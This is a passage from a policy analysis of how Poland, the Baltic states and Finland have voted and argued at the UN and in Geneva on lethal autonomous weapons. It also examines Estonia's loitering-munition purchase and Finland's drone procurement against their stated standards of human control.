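None of the five spoke under its own name to explain its vote on the 2024 resolution, judging by the speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The United States spoke for a group of states. In 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for a group, and again none of the five spoke alone, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Neither list identifies the states in the group, so either group may have included some of the five.

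In the same committee in 2025, all five countries explained their votes on the resolution about the anti-personnel mine ban treaty, which they had decided to leave. Each government apparently felt obliged to give its reasons on landmines. On autonomous weapons, their reasons have to be inferred from the pattern of votes, and several explanations are plausible.

A wish to keep the subject in Geneva explains the timing of the Baltic states' votes well. They voted yes when the General Assembly asked for a report, abstained when it created a forum in New York, and voted yes again once the forum was gone. The votes on individual paragraphs also fit this explanation. In the 2024 plenary, operative paragraphs 7 to 11 each drew 19 to 21 abstentions, while the others put to a vote each drew 8 to 12. Paragraphs 7 to 11, which come just before the last one, are probably those that set up the New York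 consultations.

Opposition to the new forum was also wider than the final vote suggests. On paragraph 9, 24 states voted no or abstained, compared with 18 on the resolution as a whole. At least six states therefore withheld support from the paragraph but did not vote no or abstain on the full text. One paragraph of the preamble also drew 20 abstentions.

The weakness of this explanation is that many governments that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva still voted yes. In May 2025, 21 states jointly declared that a process outside the GGE would be a step backwards. Sixteen of them had voted for the 2024 resolution five months earlier, all except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania.

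The sponsors had also tried to meet the objection. Stop Killer Robots thought the sponsors had taken care to draft the 2024 text to complement the GGE's mandate. So a state could prefer Geneva and still vote for the text, and something else must have led these five to abstain.

**Solidarity with Ukraine.** Only seven states voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024: Nicaragua, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. All but Nicaragua lie in an almost unbroken strip from the Gulf of Finland to the Black Sea. These six neighbours are unlikely to have changed their votes in the same year without consulting each other or at least sharing a concern. Five of them changed back in 2025.

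Consultation among the governments does not show that they voted out of loyalty, however. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons and still voted yes, as did Norway and Finland, which border Russia, and Moldova, which borders Ukraine. Ukraine and the other five governments may simply have seen the same risk. Ukraine was fighting with drones that increasingly relied on software, and the others had reason to expect that they might need such drones too. They may have thought that the resolution's warning about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict was addressed to the wrong side.

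Opposition to a binding treaty does not explain the change in the Baltic votes well. The 2025 text still included the Secretary-General's call for a treaty, although the sponsors had softened it from concluding negotiations to starting them, and the Assembly itself now referred to future negotiations. A government that abstained in 2024 because it feared a treaty therefore had reason to abstain again in 2025. The Baltic states almost certainly did not abstain again, though they may still dislike the idea of a treaty.

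The Baltic states' votes moved in the opposite direction to those of the United States, even though allies on the eastern flank depend heavily on Washington. The Baltic states abstained in the year the United States voted yes, and returned to voting yes in the year it voted no.

The first two reasons together are the most likely explanation. Many Western governments preferred Geneva, and those that felt closest to the war were less willing to accept the new forum to vote with a friendly majority. No delegation confirmed this in a national explanation, so it remains an inference from the voting record.

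### Poland's second abstention

Poland abstained again in 2025, when it no longer had the New York consultations to object to and Ukraine was no longer abstaining. The two better explanations for 2024 therefore do not explain this vote. The text still included the goal of negotiations and the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Opposition to a treaty is the strongest explanation for Poland's abstention, though it is the weakest for the Baltic states.

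Another vote that day helps narrow down the reason for Poland's abstention on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Poland is not among the ten states that the United Nations lists as voting against or abstaining. Since its delegation was present to abstain on autonomous weapons, it very probably voted for the resolution on military AI.

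That resolution set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva, separate from the GGE. Poland seems to have accepted new UN talks on military AI in general and withheld its support only from the text that pointed towards rules for a kind of weapon. China and Türkiye, which both have large drone industries, were the only other states to support the first text and abstain on the second. This is at most suggestive of a shared motive, because Poland's interests differ from theirs in other ways, and the United States and Israel voted against both texts.

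Poland did not vote no, which six states did. An abstention left it free to join a later consensus in Geneva without contradicting itself.

### Two joint statements from 2025

Joint statements are more informative than votes in one respect, because the signatories agree to specific sentences. The votes combine the questions of where states should discuss autonomous weapons and whether they should start negotiating, but two joint statements from 2025 separate them.

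Poland, the three Baltic states and Finland all signed the statement that Australia's delegate, Sean Minehan, read out at the New York consultations on 12 May 2025. *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025) sets out the argument of its 21 signatories that the GGE has the military, technical and legal expertise and offers the best chance of an outcome that all states might accept. The signatories said a process elsewhere "would take us backwards rather than forwards".

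Supporters of the New York forum pointed out in response that many UN members are not parties to the CCW, and Human Rights Watch argued that the General Assembly would give more room to ethics, human rights and the spread of weapons to new users. On membership, the joint statement notes that states outside the CCW can attend the GGE as observers and invites them to join. It does not address the harder complaint that one state can stop the GGE from deciding anything.

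That complaint is odd for the Eastern flank states, because they joined an appeal for the venue that Russia also prefers and where it has a veto. The likely reason is the phrase "universal acceptance". A treaty that Poland obeyed and Russia ignored would leave Poland worse off, whereas a Geneva text could not be adopted without Russia's consent. A critic would answer that Russia could just as easily sign a treaty and then break it.

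The signatories of the May statement mention accountability and say that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they say little about how people should control weapons and never use the word "control". This matters for loitering munitions, because an officer who sends one to search an area for trucks can be fully responsible for what it hits even though nobody can call it back. All five governments endorsed the principle that this officer must answer for the strike, but they did not say in this text that somebody must be able to stop it.

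Four months later, Finland went further and signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Poland and the Baltic states did not sign. Thirty-nine parties to the CCW joined the statement, and three observer states associated themselves with it. The group called the Chair's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said it was ready to move ahead within the CCW. It supported the two-tier approach and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle.

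Finland's two signatures are consistent with each other, since the May statement concerns the venue and the September statement concerns the next step in that venue. Nine of the 21 states that signed in May also signed in September, including France, Germany, Denmark and Sweden. The 12 that did not included Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, as well as the Baltic states and Poland. Among Western allies, the position of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania therefore looks less unusual here than in the 2024 vote.

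The September call for negotiations also had less support among the May signatories than the 2024 resolution. All nine that joined the call had voted for the resolution, but so had seven of the 12 that did not join. The group wrote only of "an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding, although it pointed to the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as the model for the draft.

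A missing signature is weaker evidence of a state's position than an abstention, because a ministry may not have cleared the text in time, or may have agreed with it but thought it premature. The rise in support to more than 70 states by September 2026 does not show whether the Baltic states or Poland added their support, because most of the new supporters were African states.

### The five at the 2026 Review Conference

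The preparatory committee for the Review Conference met in September 2026, a few days after the GGE adopted the set of elements. Austria and Germany each aligned themselves with a statement the European Union was due to deliver before adding national remarks, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript.

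The EU's members, which include all five Eastern flank states, wanted different things. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate and called this a legal, ethical and moral imperative. France wanted the conference to endorse the GGE's report and then adopt a new mandate to discuss a future instrument. Germany said only that it looked forward to moving on. An EU statement has to be acceptable to both Austria, which sponsors the General Assembly resolutions, and Poland, which abstained on two of them. A state that speaks only through the EU therefore reveals very little about where it stands between Austria's position and Poland's.

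The November 2026 proposals offer a better comparison. None of the five countries was among the seven states that proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027. Three of the seven, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, are EU members, and all three had also sponsored the 2025 First Committee resolution. None of the five appears in Stop Killer Robots' list of the resolution's 31 sponsors.

This is unsurprising for Poland and the Baltic states, but it shows a limit to Finland's support. Finland voted yes each time and signed the September 2025 call for negotiations, but it let others draft the more ambitious proposals. It may have agreed with the seven and seen no need to add its name, or it may have thought their timetable too fast for the United States and other military powers to accept.

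The conference then adopted the two-year mandate by consensus, so neither the five states nor Russia nor the United States blocked it. Poland could accept the mandate because it does not promise a treaty, and Finland could accept it because drafting continues. While the legal form remains undecided, Finland and Poland can join the consensus without having to disagree in public.

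## Estonia: an early theory of control and long-range loitering munitions

In Geneva in 2018 and 2019, Estonian diplomats set out what people have to do for a weapon to count as under human control, which is hard to tell from a government's votes. In May 2023, Estonia signed a contract worth more than 100 million euros for long-range loitering munitions.

### The working paper of August 2018

In August 2018 Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper, *Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to the GGE (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck 2018), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the joint paper's main passages.

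The two governments distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Automation means "known, predictable pre-programmed responses in any situation in a defined task". Autonomy is the capability to perform a given task in a "self-sufficient and self-governing manner". Independence would mean that a system could define its own ultimate goals.

A mine that explodes when a vehicle drives over it is automated. A munition sent to destroy a radar is autonomous if it works out where to search and when to dive. Estonia and Finland acknowledge that the line between automation and autonomy is not clear-cut. The munition would be independent only if it could judge a railway bridge more important than the radar and attack that instead. No army can buy an independent weapon in this sense, and there is little apparent reason to want one.

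Other governments defined autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2018 France reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for machines with total autonomy and no human supervision after activation, and said that none yet existed. China said that year that it would support a ban, but its definition covered only weapons that learn by themselves and have indiscriminate effects. Tõnis Idarand (2023), in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, a study for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, points out that such weapons would already be illegal, so the ban would change nothing. Estonia, by contrast, counted every weapon that can select and engage targets without human intervention, including some that armies already use, and saw no need to ban them as a class.

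Estonia and Finland start from the principle that humans must retain ultimate control over decisions of life and death. They do not derive it from any single rule of international law, but call human control "an important and likely indispensable way" for people to keep violence lawful. If control is a means of obeying other rules, a weapon that obeyed them in some other way would be acceptable, a possibility the word "likely" leaves open. A separate rule requiring control would make a weapon without it unlawful even if it only ever hit enemy tanks.

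Estonia and Finland argue that control can be meaningful even if nobody exercises it at the moment the weapon delivers force, which is their most important point for loitering munitions. An officer could therefore exercise all control before launch. They add that understanding the delay and how a situation develops is crucial when commanders define a task and authorise lethal force. They emphasise what the commander knows at the start. In his account of meaningful human control, Moyes also wanted users to have good information, but he thought a person must be able to intervene later where necessary.

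### What Estonia would not prohibit

Estonia also made statements of its own in 2018, which Kayser and Beck summarise. It was not convinced that states needed a new binding instrument or that weapons with autonomous functions are inherently unlawful, and it wanted states to assess such weapons case by case. It described autonomy as a property of functions, not of a whole weapon, and excluded any platform that relies on an operator to make targeting decisions in real time.

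Estonia called control and judgement essential in the use of force, but also "flexible terms". It argued that people exercise them at many "touchpoints" in a weapon's life, which together must provide enough control to comply with IHL. The GGE listed these touchpoints in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). They run from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and training, to "use and abort" and an assessment afterwards. The GGE added that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, but only where possible or feasible. Estonia considered the decision to use the weapon perhaps the most critical touchpoint.

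Under a theory of this kind, ample control at some stages can hide its absence at another. Careful testing at the factory does not help the driver of a school bus who turns into the target area ten minutes after launch. Estonia answered that an operator can sometimes gain control over force by giving up the ability to adjust it, as with precision-guided munitions. The argument holds for a guided bomb, because a person chooses the point of impact and the guidance makes a hit there more likely. It also holds for terminal guidance locked on a vehicle the pilot has picked. It is much weaker for a munition that searches an area, because no person has chosen an object for the guidance to hit.

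### A commander's confidence

In March 2019, Estonia turned the theory into something closer to a test. The Permanent Mission of Estonia's *Statement by Estonia* (2019) told the GGE that humans must exercise whatever control a weapon needs to operate consistently with international law, and that the precise kind of control depends on the weapon and where an army uses it. Taken alone, the formula is nearly circular, because it defines the right amount of control as the amount that produces lawful results.

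The rest of the statement is more useful because it gives separate duties to the state and to its soldiers. Before it deploys a weapon, a state must be able to confirm that an operator can use it consistently with IHL. Commanders and operators must then judge each use. They may rely on autonomous functions "only if they are confident" that the system will not lead to breaches of the law or other unintended consequences. They must base this confidence on the weapon's fixed and programmable features and on the operational situation at the time.

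The standard is quite strict on paper. It requires more than a low likelihood of harm, and "other unintended consequences" covers more than violations of law, such as wrecking an empty ambulance by mistake even if nobody committed a crime. But the standard depends on the commander's confidence, and Estonia did not specify what evidence should support it or how long after launch the "situation prevailing at the time" still counts. The situation at launch and at impact is nearly the same for a weapon that strikes within a minute, but may differ for one that circles for an hour.

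Estonia's reasoning about distinction explains why it set no further requirements for the weapon itself. Some delegations argued that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate because they cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. Estonia was "puzzled" by this, since international law applies to states and people, and a weapon has no legal duties to breach. This is legally correct and keeps responsibility with people, but in practice a commander who relies on software to recognise targets still has to know how often the software misidentifies them.

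As in 2018, Estonia held that control comes from a combination of human interventions and not from any one of them alone. It cited an Australian paper on a "system of control" as a helpful example. On policy, Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence*, record that Estonia remained unconvinced by a new treaty but would support a political declaration. It thought states could agree on three points:

- International law applies fully to all weapon systems.
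- States should take practical measures to verify that the weapons they develop and acquire can be used lawfully.
- States must have mechanisms of command, control and individual accountability.

Estonia expected a declaration to be fairly abstract, with the detail in a separate set of best practices.

### Idarand's case against a treaty

Idarand worked at the Estonian foreign ministry from 1993 before he joined the Tallinn centre in 2020. He gives his own views in the paper but also reports the government's position. In early 2023, Estonia still held that existing law suffices and that states could supplement it with non-binding measures if necessary. Estonian diplomats supported this by pointing to cyber operations, which existing IHL covers although its drafters had never seen a computer network attack.

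By then Estonia's and Finland's positions had diverged somewhat. When the 2021 Review Conference only extended the GGE's mandate, Finland joined 15 other states in a statement of dissatisfaction, but Estonia did not.

Idarand's main practical objection to a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. The same drone can attack under remote control or autonomously, and an inspector who arrives afterwards may be unable to tell which happened. Experience in Ukraine partly supports this, since observers have mistaken human piloting for AI guidance. But wreckage can also be informative, as with the Russian V2U drones, so verification is perhaps slow and incomplete rather than impossible.

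He prefers codes of conduct, national guidelines and stronger Article 36 reviews of new weapons. States carry out these reviews without common standards, and the reviews can require more money and expertise than a small state has, so he recommends cooperation. He thought the next tangible result in Geneva might be a guide to applying IHL, similar to a British proposal that referred to the *Tallinn Manual*, a handbook on international law in cyberspace. The GGE has since gone further than he expected, but its instrument may still be non-binding, so Estonia could yet get the political document it favoured in 2019.

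Idarand also has strategic reasons for his legal argument. He fears that public disapproval and regulation will slow down democracies while less scrupulous adversaries gain an advantage, and he cites Ukraine as proof that skilful use of new technology helps smaller armies. Estonia also has an industry to protect, with several companies working on military robots, loitering munitions and swarms, although in early 2023 Idarand found none developing what he would call a lethal autonomous weapon. He worries about the European Defence Fund, which is barred from financing lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no possibility of meaningful control over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. That rule governs EU research money, not a ministry's purchases from its own budget.

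Milrem Robotics, a leading Estonian maker of military robots, has promised more than the Estonian government has. Its ethics policy prohibits the development of any system that can fire a weapon without meaningful human control, and it requires the same commitment from clients and partners. However, the company can change this policy at any time, and "meaningful" is as hard to define here as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

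Estonians seem to want more supervision than the 2018 paper requires. Idarand reports the main results of a survey that the Estonian Military Academy published in January 2022, a month before the full-scale invasion. Of the respondents, 89 per cent found it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons, and 83 per cent thought human supervision necessary for trust in machines. Yet 60 per cent accepted the development of armed unmanned ground vehicles under strict regulation, and only 20 per cent wanted a ban. Opinion may have changed since.

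Estonia's signature on the joint statement of May 2025 fits this record, since it told the GGE in 2019 that the CCW was the more appropriate forum. This gives some support to the view that Estonia abstained on the 2024 resolution because it objected to the New York forum. Estonia's earlier statements were much more specific about control than the joint statement.

### The contract of May 2023

Estonia and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a large Israeli arms manufacturer, announced a contract for loitering munitions on 2 May 2023. The press release, published in EDR Magazine as *Estonia has signed a contract with Israel Aerospace Industries* (2023), describes the contract as one of the most expensive defence purchases Estonia had ever made. The contract's stated purpose is to increase Estonia's indirect fire, meaning fire at targets the crew cannot see directly. The munitions would join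 extended-range artillery ammunition, anti-ship missiles and rocket launchers.

Hanno Pevkur, then defence minister, explained the purchase in Globes' *Israel Aerospace wins €100m Estonian munitions deal*. He said Russia had caused much of the destruction in Ukraine through indirect fire, so the importance of such fire "cannot be overestimated". He was treating the munition as a kind of artillery, which may explain why he did not discuss autonomy there. Artillery crews also fire at targets they cannot see and cannot call a shell back, but a shell lands within a minute or two, near where the crew aimed it, and does not search for targets in flight.

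Pevkur put the price at 100 million euros, while a procurement spokesperson told Fiorenza (2023), of the defence publication Janes, that it was over 100 million but declined to be exact. According to Overt Defense's *Estonia Orders Israel Aerospace Industries’ Loitering Munitions* (2023), neither side disclosed the quantity or the model, beyond calling the weapon "stealthy". The order was firm, with deliveries due to begin in 2024, but without the quantity nobody can work out from the price how many strikes Estonia bought.

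Which model Estonia bought matters more for human control than how many it bought, but reports differ on the model. Overt Defense identified a mock-up at the signing as a Mini Harop, while Fiorenza identified it as a Mini Harpy. IAI sent out photographs of the Mini Harpy and the Harop. The Mini Harpy is the better guess, but the mock-up may not match what Estonia bought.

### Four questions about the munition

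IAI's loitering munitions differ in how they find targets. The original Harpy homes in on enemy radar emissions and attacks without an operator. The Harop carries a camera, and an operator watching the video selects the target. IAI presented the Mini Harpy in 2019 as a combination of the two, with both a radar-homing seeker and a camera. It has a range of about 100 kilometres and can stay in the air for about two hours. If Estonia bought the Mini Harpy, whether an operator selects the target depends on how the crew uses it.

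| | Operator attacks by camera | Seeker homes in on a radar |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The operator, from the video | The seeker, among the radars it detects |
| Can it attack without a link? | Unclear without the exact model and software | Yes in principle, since homing needs no link |
| Can a person abort? | Yes, while the link holds | Only if the munition still has a working link |
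| What limits apply? | Flight time, plus whatever the crew sets | Flight time, emitting targets, plus whatever the crew sets |

When an operator steers it by camera, the munition resembles a piloted drone with a much longer range. Its weak point is the link, which has to work over tens of kilometres despite heavy enemy jamming. A person always makes the final decision if the munition breaks off its attack when it loses contact. If it can continue to a target the operator has already marked, the last human decision comes slightly earlier, as with terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones.

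With radar homing, the munition meets Estonia's 2018 definition of an autonomous weapon system. Idarand notes that the ICRC also counts loitering weapons that attack radars as autonomous. On the Chair's reading, paragraph 25 would cover the munition even if Estonian crews always used the camera.

At this range the crew is also likely to need other sensors to know where to send the munition. In 2021 Estonia proposed that the GGE's discussion should include AI that supplies information about targets, as part of a larger "system of systems". This was a broad proposal for a country that wanted no new treaty. If Estonia applied it to its own purchase, it would have to consider the role of the software that proposed the search area, as well as that of the munition, in picking the target.

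The time, area and target type that an Estonian crew may set depend on the software and the rules of engagement, and the 2023 announcement covers neither.

### Against Estonia's own tests

The purchase easily passes the 2018 test. Under that test, a commander who understands the delay and the likely course of events may authorise a strike, lose contact with the munition and still have exercised control. Almost any purchase would pass, because the paper requires the commander to have a certain level of understanding but does not limit what the weapon may do.

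The 2019 test is harder, and the result depends on the mission. An officer who sends a munition to destroy an air-defence radar 60 kilometres away in a sparsely populated forest has good grounds for confidence, because military radars are recognisable by their emissions and usually belong to a lawful target. The grounds are weaker near a town. Airports and ships also use radar, and a vehicle-mounted set may have moved next to a block of flats since launch. An operator with a working camera link could notice this and break off the attack, but a seeker that follows the signal could not. If the munition could search for trucks by itself across a populated district, hardly any commander could honestly claim to be confident that nothing unintended would happen.

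Estonia's idea of control at many touchpoints is also harder to apply when a country imports its weapons. IAI made the design decisions long before Estonia signed. The Estonian ministry could choose the model, test it, train crews and write the rules for using it, but it depended on IAI for knowledge of how the seeker and software behave. Article 36 covers acquiring weapons as well as developing them, so Estonia has to carry out its own legal review. That review should have established whether the munition can be used lawfully, as the 2019 statement requires before deployment. Without its findings, outsiders cannot tell how far a commander's confidence would be justified.

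Estonia developed its view of control at least four years before the contract, so it did not devise that view to justify the purchase. The purchase also broke no promise, because Estonia had never committed to having a person approve each target in real time. Its 2018 position excludes from the discussion drones that a pilot steers by video to the point of impact, so they raise no difficulty under it. The doubtful cases are long-range missions in which the munition finds its own target after launch. Estonia's 2019 standard would allow some of these strikes and rule out others with the same weapon.

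## Finland: support for negotiations alongside a growing drone force

Finland and Estonia wrote the 2018 paper on human control together, but Estonia thinks existing law is enough, while Finland wants new international rules. Finland voted for the 2024 resolution on which Estonia abstained. Finland's border with Russia, at about 1,340 kilometres, is by far the longest of the five, and its army is teaching conscripts to fly drones that can carry explosives.

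### The ban that Finland stopped seeking

In December 2019, when Finland was still outside NATO, a centre-left coalition under Sanna Marin took office. In its *Programme of Prime Minister Sanna Marin's Government 10 December 2019* (2019), the Finnish Government promised to work for global regulation of autonomous weapons, aiming to "prohibit the development and production of weapons systems based on artificial intelligence".

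Taken literally, this goal would have covered a drone that uses AI to follow a truck its pilot has already chosen. It might have missed an older munition that homes in on radar signals without AI, although nobody chooses its target. The coalition probably meant fully autonomous weapons. Paavo Arhinmäki, a member of parliament for the Left Alliance, one of the coalition parties, read it that way, and by May 2021 he was complaining about the lack of results. In *Kirjallinen kysymys autonomisista asejärjestelmistä* ("Written question on autonomous weapon systems"), Arhinmäki (2021) counted about 30 states that were actively promoting a ban treaty and ten EU members that cooperated more closely on one, but Finland was in neither group.

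Pekka Haavisto, the foreign minister, answered three weeks later. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, published the Swedish version of his reply as *Svar på skriftligt spörsmål om autonoma vapensystem* (2021). Haavisto considered a treaty banning the weapons outright unrealistic and said that only one EU country had declared support for it. He wanted the states that develop the technology to commit to the rules, and thought a code of conduct or similar political document was the best option at that stage. He insisted that people must always direct decisions to use lethal force and that states should not develop fully autonomous weapons that are wholly outside human control. He saw the central question as how much control is enough and how to secure it in practice.

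Haavisto wrote this eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot explain why Finland gave up on a ban.

### The joint positions of 2022

A year later Finland was promoting a compromise. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden jointly wrote a paper for the GGE's July session. In that paper (GGE on LAWS, 2022), the seven states proposed the two-tier approach. They argued that weapons unable to comply with IHL were already "de facto prohibited" and that states had more to do to put this into effect at national level. They also asked states to commit to outlawing fully autonomous lethal weapons.

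The words "de facto prohibited" were useful diplomatically because governments that saw no gap in the law could agree to write down a prohibition they already accepted, while those that wanted a treaty would gain a text to build on. SIPRI judged that states' positions moved closer in the 2022 talks and that most could agree on a two-tier approach as one possible way forward.

On 16 November 2022, at the annual meeting of the CCW parties, Germany delivered a joint statement on behalf of the same seven states plus Italy and Luxembourg. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) lists it under the debate on the GGE's report. Because seven of the nine wrote the July paper, it is the best guide to what they had in common. Poland made its own statement in the same debate, and no Baltic state spoke individually at the meeting. Seven of the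 nine were already NATO members, and Finland and Sweden had applied that May.

### Finland's version of the two tiers

Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and two months later Petteri Orpo's right-wing coalition replaced Marin's government. On 16 May 2024 Finland sent the UN Secretary-General its views on autonomous weapons (Finland 2024). It supports negotiations on "principles or regulations, such as an international agreement", and accepts either a politically or a legally binding result. As in 2021, it wants the countries that develop, produce and use these weapons to take part. It prefers the GGE as the forum and says that other initiatives must not contravene the GGE's objectives.

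Finland's first tier would ban weapons that operate "without any form of human involvement" and outside a responsible human chain of command. By this, Finland means systems that can set their own objectives, or change or carry out their mission without any human validation.

Almost no weapon that an army might want to buy falls into this tier. If a munition searches an area of five kilometres by five for trucks, an officer's approval of the area, the type of target and the time counts as human involvement. The munition therefore stays in the second tier, even though nobody sees the truck it hits. The Russian V2U drones that reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 to attack vehicles and civilians are harder to classify. If software made that decision, their tier could depend on whether anyone had approved such diversions beforehand.

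The first tier usually covers weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Finland agrees that states should not use, acquire or develop such weapons, but considers them illegal under existing law.

Most of Finland's demands are in the second tier, which covers every other weapon with autonomous functions. Finland asks for appropriate levels of human involvement, accountability, transparency, foreseeability, legal reviews, and measures to reduce risk when a state develops, produces, purchases or deploys a weapon. A footnote requires a "specific and limited mission framework". Commanders must set targets and limits on time and area, and a person must approve any substantial change. Estonia's 2019 test relied on the commander's confidence and required no such limits. Finland also asked for more than it got in Geneva, where negotiators cut predictability from the set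 of elements in September 2026.

In the same footnote, Finland wrote that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection" if the state has ensured compliance with IHL in some other way. A drone may therefore finish its attack after jamming has cut the link. Finland does not require that a person be able to abort the strike. Its approval rule would not require new approval if a school bus drove into the search area half an hour after launch, because the mission framework would not have changed.

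Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) that Finland supports two tiers but has failed to state its position on a treaty clearly. Finland's 2024 submission makes it fairly clear that the country would take part in negotiations and accept either legal form, but not which form it would prefer or whether it would join a treaty that Russia had refused to sign.

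### A complaint from Finnish campaigners

Sadankomitea, a Finnish peace organisation, published two statements to parliament from the national campaign against autonomous weapons. In the first, the campaign objected to the government's 2024 foreign and security policy report (Sadankomitea, 2024). The campaigners thought the government had moved away from taking the initiative on regulation and towards developing and fielding the weapons, provided this was done responsibly and in line with international law.

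The government added to the campaigners' suspicion when it said in its defence report of December 2024 that the Defence Forces were researching and developing unmanned and autonomous systems for varied tasks. Sadankomitea (2025) was surprised that autonomous systems had been a research priority, because the government had said in the earlier report that Finland would continue to refrain from developing weapons beyond human control.

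The two reports contradict each other only if every autonomous weapon is beyond human control, which Finland has denied since 2018. The campaigners have a stronger case that Finland's emphasis has changed. In a submission on military AI in April 2025, Finland (2025) told the UN that autonomous unmanned systems were growing in importance and that a "technological edge can also compensate for numerical inferiority". The 2024 submission omits the 2019 goal of banning AI-based weapons. Finland's position against weapons outside human control, however, is almost the same as Haavisto's in 2021, despite the invasion, NATO membership and a change of government.

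### Kakko's case for the word "meaningful"

Finland wrote of meaningful human "involvement", which sounds weaker than "control". Yeti Kakko, then a research intern at the Finnish think tank SaferGlobe, regarded such variants as essentially the same and defended the better-known "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022), Kakko argues that "meaningful" adds something plain "human control" lacks.

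Kakko imagines a person in a box with a screen, where a system suggests an action and the person presses yes or no. A human has made the decision, but people tend to trust machines, so the person will agree unless there is a reason for doubt. If a person and a machine both choose correctly 99 times out of 100, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the person. Kakko prefers the person because only a person can be held responsible for the one wrong choice.

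Operators also need to understand the system, though not in every detail. Kakko borrows a comparison with a toaster. Most people could not explain exactly how one works, but they have a reliable idea of how it turns bread into toast. An operator who knows only that a weapon "works" cannot predict how it will behave in a surprising situation, and so may abort too late.

Another argument comes from Finnish tax law. The tax administration's software made around 120,000 decisions a year without an official, and some people had to pay twice. The Deputy Ombudsman ruled the procedure unconstitutional, partly because taxpayers could not reach an official who knew about their case. Kakko reasons that people who refuse to let software decide their taxes on its own should demand at least as much human involvement in decisions to kill. The higher stakes make this a strong argument, since a tax office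 can refund money. It is weaker on feasibility, because a tax office has weeks to check a case while a crew facing a missile has seconds.

Finally, Kakko argues that the "last resort" exception for autonomous weapons in a European Parliament resolution would permit their development without control, because an army can only use a weapon as a last resort if it has already developed it. Requiring meaningful control in every case would close this loophole.

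Kakko's view of existing law lies between those of the two camps in Geneva. Opponents of new rules say that IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, which would include any weapon entirely outside human control. Kakko replies that this does not settle where in the chain of command someone must exercise control. Kakko thinks ordinary human control may be enough for legal liability but not for moral responsibility, so meaningful control adds to existing law. Meaningful control does not amount to a ban either, and Kakko thinks it could make the use of autonomous weapons acceptable.

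Kakko says that if a weapon has proved able to comply with IHL, the requirement of meaningful control moves up from the field to the people who decide to activate it. This is the weak point, because a general at headquarters knows less than the person in the box about what is on the road at that moment. Finland's 2024 footnote has the same difficulty, since a commander can carefully approve a mission framework and still know nothing about the particular vehicle the munition will hit.

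### From camera drones to armed drones

Finland's first small drones were camera drones. The Defence Forces started with the Anafi Thermal SE, a quadcopter from the French company Parrot, and from 2023 used large numbers of the Anafi USA, according to EDR Magazine's *Finnish Defence Forces to procure Parrot ANAFI UKR micro-UAV systems*. They then ordered the Anafi UKR, which Parrot developed using lessons from Ukraine. Nordic Defence Sector's *Finnish Defense purchases Parrot Anafi UKR* puts the order at nearly 15 million euros including VAT. The Defence Forces Logistics Command bought the drones through NATO's procurement agency, which had a framework agreement with the Finnish company Boston Group, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland strengthens UAV capability*. Deliveries were due from early 2026. The price includes spare parts and other equipment, so the number of drones cannot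 be calculated from it.

The next contract was a multi-year agreement for FPV drones, which the Logistics Command signed with the Finnish company Insta on 24 August 2026. It is worth up to 14 million euros, including options, training, spare parts and maintenance, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland buys FPV drones from Insta for 14 million euros*. The Defence Forces bought the drones mainly to train conscripts, but the Logistics Command says they can carry weapons. Insta makes them in 7-inch and 10-inch sizes, and Rozouvan's *Insta Group signs FPV UAS deal with Finnish Defence Forces* reports that the army already has the first ones.

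The training programme is probably more important than the price. The army began teaching conscripts to fly FPV drones at the Army Academy in autumn 2025 and extended the training to other brigade-level units at the start of 2026. The Insta drones will allow all these units to teach it. Finnish conscripts go into the reserve, so each intake adds people who can fly attack drones from any manufacturer in wartime.

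Together the Parrot and Insta orders are worth at most about 29 million euros, less than a third of the price of Estonia's loitering munitions. Neither includes a long-range weapon comparable to Estonia's.

Finland may also buy larger drones. On 22 November 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reported that Finland planned to buy multi-role drones in 2027. The army had begun trials at Rovajärvi, a training area in Lapland, and had invited Ukrainian instructors. Pasi Välimäki, the army's commander, said the trials would show how different manufacturers' systems perform in northern conditions. Cedar News' *Puolustusvoimat vahvistaa lennokkikalustoaan* (2026) ("The Defence Forces strengthen their drone fleet") describes the systems as heavy. The army is still comparing manufacturers and has not yet chosen a supplier.

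### What a Finnish pilot decides

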